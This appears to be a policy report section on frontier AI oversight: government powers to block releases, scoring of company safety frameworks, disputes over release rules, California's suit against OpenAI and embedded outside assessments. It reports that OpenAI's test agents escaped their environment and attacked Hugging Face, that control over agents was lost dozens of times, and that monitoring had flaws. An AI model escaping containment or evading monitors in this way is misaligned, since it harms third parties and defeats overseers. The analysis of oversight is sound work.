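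Some developers accept part of this argument. In a June statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. The company later drafted a bill under which the Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent tests, backed by government authority to block models, and risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally.

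A court would make arbitrary orders less likely, but the details could make the power to block a release almost useless. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, notes that much depends on the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent", and that regulated companies tend to propose standards they can meet. If officials had to prove that a disaster was likely within days, they could rarely stop a model that was dangerous because of what thousands of users might do with it over a year. Anthropic had not published the full draft by late October, so outsiders couldn't check how it handled these points.

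Other critics think blocking individual releases is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. A ban would avoid bargaining over each model, but somebody would still have to test whether humans could control a particular system.

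Delaying a release deprives users of its benefits, and the loss varies greatly between models. In a hypothetical case where a month's delay costs users $100 million in lost benefits and a failure would cause $5 billion in damage, the delay is worthwhile if the review has more than a 2% chance of preventing the failure. The chance may well be above 2% for a model that can break into well-defended networks, but it is surely far below that for one that summarises meetings. A short review of a few highly capable models is therefore much easier to defend than a review of every model.

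Favouritism is the more serious danger in the American system. A security firm that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors can win their customers. The June order says early access should promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but it sets out no detailed criteria for choosing partners. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a firm that isn't chosen couldn't use the order to challenge its exclusion in court.

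Governments could avoid much of this problem by setting conditions instead of choosing customers. They might require a developer to verify identities, limit access to approved networks and report attacks, and then let it serve any customer who meets those conditions. Governments would still need a way to exclude an organisation for security reasons, but they should have to record the reason and let a court examine it, in private if the evidence is secret.

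Similarly, an emergency power could let officials suspend a hosted model immediately, but the order would lapse after perhaps seven days unless a judge confirmed it. Under such a rule, the government would have had to show its evidence on Fable 5 within a week. For open weights, a somewhat longer hold before publication would be reasonable when there is strong evidence of danger.

Any of these powers requires people who can test the models. The American testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (WSOC-TV, 2026). Under a licensing system, a shortage of testers would delay every developer waiting for approval. With a power to restrict, officials could concentrate on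 the few models that worry them most, though they would have to find out about them in time.

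## Do companies follow their own release rules?

Most current laws let developers write their own release rules, so the public depends on the companies to follow them. Outsiders can check whether the rules are specific enough for anyone to tell when a company has broken them, whether promised documents appeared on time, and whether each release decision followed the rules.

The release decision itself is the hardest part for an outsider to check. Anyone can read a company's framework or compare the date of a system card with the date of a launch. But checking the decision requires the test results that the approvers had, including unpublished ones, and knowledge of how the company interpreted its own rule at the time. The company holds nearly all of this information and has a reason to interpret it favourably.

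### How specific are the frameworks?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared twelve developers' written promises with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria and gave reasons and suggestions for improvement with each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, the "peer ceiling", so companies could triple the median score by adopting commitments that their rivals have already made.

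| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying possible harms | 16% | 47% |
| Setting limits on risk and measuring it | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored near zero for commitments to look for dangers they had not already listed. None reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development, so a company could keep its commitment without pausing.

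These scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a high score doesn't show that a company is safe. Suppose one company promises 60 useful measures and carries out 30, while another promises 40 and carries out all 40. The first would score higher, even though the second does more. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that their scoring involves judgement. Their criteria come from a model of risk management that one of them, Siméon Campos, helped propose, so a company that manages risk well in some other way could score badly. Anthropic has also replaced the policy they scored.

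The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, with 33 indicators across six areas, and covers safety practices outside the frameworks. It is therefore more relevant to what companies do, but it still depends heavily on what they disclose.

### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google called the early version experimental, though the public could already use it. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

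Both explanations depend on a label that the developer chooses. If a company promises a report only for a "frontier" model or a "full" release, it can avoid publishing one by calling the model or release something else. A better rule would count the deadline from the date when people outside the company can first use the model.

A late card also leaves outsiders without information when it is most useful. A hospital choosing a model in the first week has to decide without the test results, and a researcher who finds a mistake in the card three weeks later can no longer influence the launch. But a card published on time can still leave out the safety tests, as DeepSeek's card for V3.2 did.

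### A disputed decision

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 led to the clearest public dispute over whether a company had followed its own release rules. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High risk for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without the safeguards its framework required. Those safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

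OpenAI replied that its framework required them only if the model could also work independently over long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model. Its tests had found no such autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed, but OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

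The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI may have described its original intention accurately, but it published its interpretation together with the decision that depended on it, so nobody outside the company could have objected in time. A company that finds an unclear rule while preparing a release should publish the clarification first. It should also say what happens when a test is inconclusive. In other cases, when OpenAI couldn't rule out a dangerous ability, it has treated the model as having it, and doing so here would have required the safeguards.

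### What California's law has added

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which made this dispute a legal matter as well as a question of reputation. Stelling and colleagues note that a violation can cost up to $1 million, although the law does not make clear what counts as one. California's attorney general would not tell Nolan whether there was an investigation.

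The law gives officials no routine way to discover violations. ARI, a campaign group that wants stronger federal rules, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's own suspicions. The Midas Project's complaint fits this prediction, since that private group found the possible violation by comparing two public documents.

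According to the Carnegie Endowment's report on the law's first year, which Ziosi helped to write, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. That decision will affect every later check, because officials can't enforce a promise that is too vague to break. The report also recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It supports the law as a first step, but its summary describes the law's aims and gives little evidence that the law has made companies safer or more careful.

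A law that enforces a company's own promises can also encourage the company to promise less, because a developer with strict, precise rules has more ways to break them than one that writes "as appropriate" throughout. Random Lengths News reports that the experts appointed by California's governor have proposed that the state address this by setting baseline standards for every company. A developer could then not reduce its legal risk by weakening its own framework below that level.

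### When a company changes the rule

A company can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it first. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, because it did not want to pause alone while less careful rivals continued.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces a list of criticisms in which Calvin says the change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy abandons commitments to slow down or stop. Calvin also objects that a separate "frontier compliance framework", which Anthropic wrote alongside the policy, contains nothing binding on internal deployment. If Anthropic is legally accountable only for the compliance framework, promises that appear only in the Responsible Scaling Policy will be harder to enforce.

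Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made. They included delaying Mythos, filtering biology requests aggressively, and supporting SB 53 and export controls. thezvi accepts that the sacrifices were substantial, but says other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

Amodei's list and the pause in releases that Anthropic announced in November are good evidence that the company will sometimes give up money for safety. But governments, customers and rivals need a firm promise to know in advance what a company will do. They can only guess from a record of good decisions, and the guess becomes less reliable if the managers change or the company comes under more financial pressure.

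OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Next Web reports that most of the document dated from December 2023 and, according to OpenAI, no longer suited its newest systems. The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating prompted the decision.

OpenAI immediately tightened one practice by requiring new monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The failure at Hugging Face was therefore partly due to a gap in the rules. A company can follow its framework exactly and still cause harm if the framework doesn't require anyone to monitor the model.

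OpenAI released Astra 16 days after announcing the rewrite. Checking that decision requires knowing which rules were in force. Companies need to correct outdated rules quickly, but Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. A published list of changes, with a reason for each, would help readers tell whether a revision fixed a rule or weakened it. A company could also apply the stricter of the old and new rules to any model it is already preparing to release.

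### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company told the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. No court has yet decided whether this is true.

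Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. He also says that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without details of each case, because losing control could mean anything from a brief visit to a forbidden website to an attack on another company.

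Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed technical and independent reports, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend much more on stopping such behaviour quickly.

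Similar failures at other companies are relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but they don't settle the allegation that it misled people. That depends on whether its public statements matched what its staff were doing. KQED reported in July that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. This is hard to reconcile with a claim of constant oversight, though a court would also have to consider exactly what OpenAI had promised and for which systems.

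The dispute over documents shows how hard it can be for outsiders to check on a company. Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas (legal orders to provide information) with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies being uncooperative. If the case continues, a judge can decide which internal records the state may see, a power that campaign groups and journalists don't have.

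### Outside assessors at OpenAI

An embedded assessment avoids some of this conflict by letting independent evaluators work inside the company with its agreement. They can examine internal systems, documents and staff practices that they couldn't reach by testing through an endpoint. METR carried out the first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026, when a METR staff member spent three weeks testing how the company monitored its internal agents.

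OpenAI then let METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers first had two days on site, and further invitations brought the total to six. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

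In September, after Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its first four agreements on 16 November.

| Assessor | Subject | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff its team may speak to |
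| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which restrict moves between an assessor and a competitor or client. These rules matter because the field is small. One writer of the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Goodfire's position is even more delicate. According to a press report relayed by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.

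#### What the assessors may publish

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer says that a team skipped a test, for example, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or records that prove it. This rule prevents a mistaken remark from becoming a public finding, but it gives OpenAI some control over criticism of itself. Apollo's right to report that OpenAI refused to confirm something is therefore valuable.

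These terms are better than those of a pilot review last summer, in which METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public got a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had since fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its deployed safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

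#### How close is this to an employee's access?

Assessors don't have access to Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Under Apollo's agreement, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about management might well stay silent.

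OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more people. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's head of frontier assurances, said assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the resources available may include source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment.

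This access is much more than a login to a hosted model, and the critics sometimes understate it. Also, Mother Jones's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. But Altman promised access like an employee's, and employees aren't normally limited to an approved list of colleagues or denied the company's main messaging service. thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step but concludes that they fall short of the promise. Mikita Balesni, who recently left OpenAI, recalled auditors negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman's pledge should have settled the matter.

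*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at GovAI, had already recommended how such arrangements should work. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who assess similar risks, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing anything else they requested. The evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether a redaction was material.

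Under the recommendations, a named senior employee would also have to respond to each report, serious unresolved concerns would go to the board, and the company would publish its plan for acting on the findings. As the practice matures, the most serious concerns could go to a government body. Without a way to escalate concerns, an assessor who finds a dangerous problem may have to choose between waiting for the company and breaking the agreement.

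Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks and Apollo's lasts four months, so both can miss later models, as annual audits can. Short assessments are still reasonable for a first attempt, since outsiders need time to learn unfamiliar systems and developers have real secrets to protect. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before the findings are published. This delay is sensible for flaws that attackers could use, provided the agreement sets a deadline.

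### Refusals that nobody sees

As thezvi points out, none of the four agreements makes it an assessor's main task to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo may find that a model behaves well, and METR may find faults that OpenAI missed, but neither result would show whether the approvers applied the company's rule when they released the model.

Public evidence about compliance is also incomplete, because a company may break a rule without anyone noticing or obey one by quietly rejecting a model. Suppose two companies each release eight models in a year, all apparently within their rules. One also privately rejects four candidates, while the other approves everything it considers. Their public records look the same, but the first company has much stronger evidence that its reviewers can stop a release. OpenAI publicly explained its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra,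 but outsiders can't count the decisions that stayed private.

The known cases don't show how often companies follow their release rules, but they do show that companies sometimes accept delays and that they interpret or rewrite their rules when a decision is difficult. To learn more, an assessor would need a complete list of the models a company considered releasing, including the ones it rejected, and the approval record for each. The assessor could pick a sample, compare the evidence for each decision with the rules in force at the time, and publish the number of mismatches without revealing unreleased products.

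OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks. Transluce would receive information about how test results affect release decisions.
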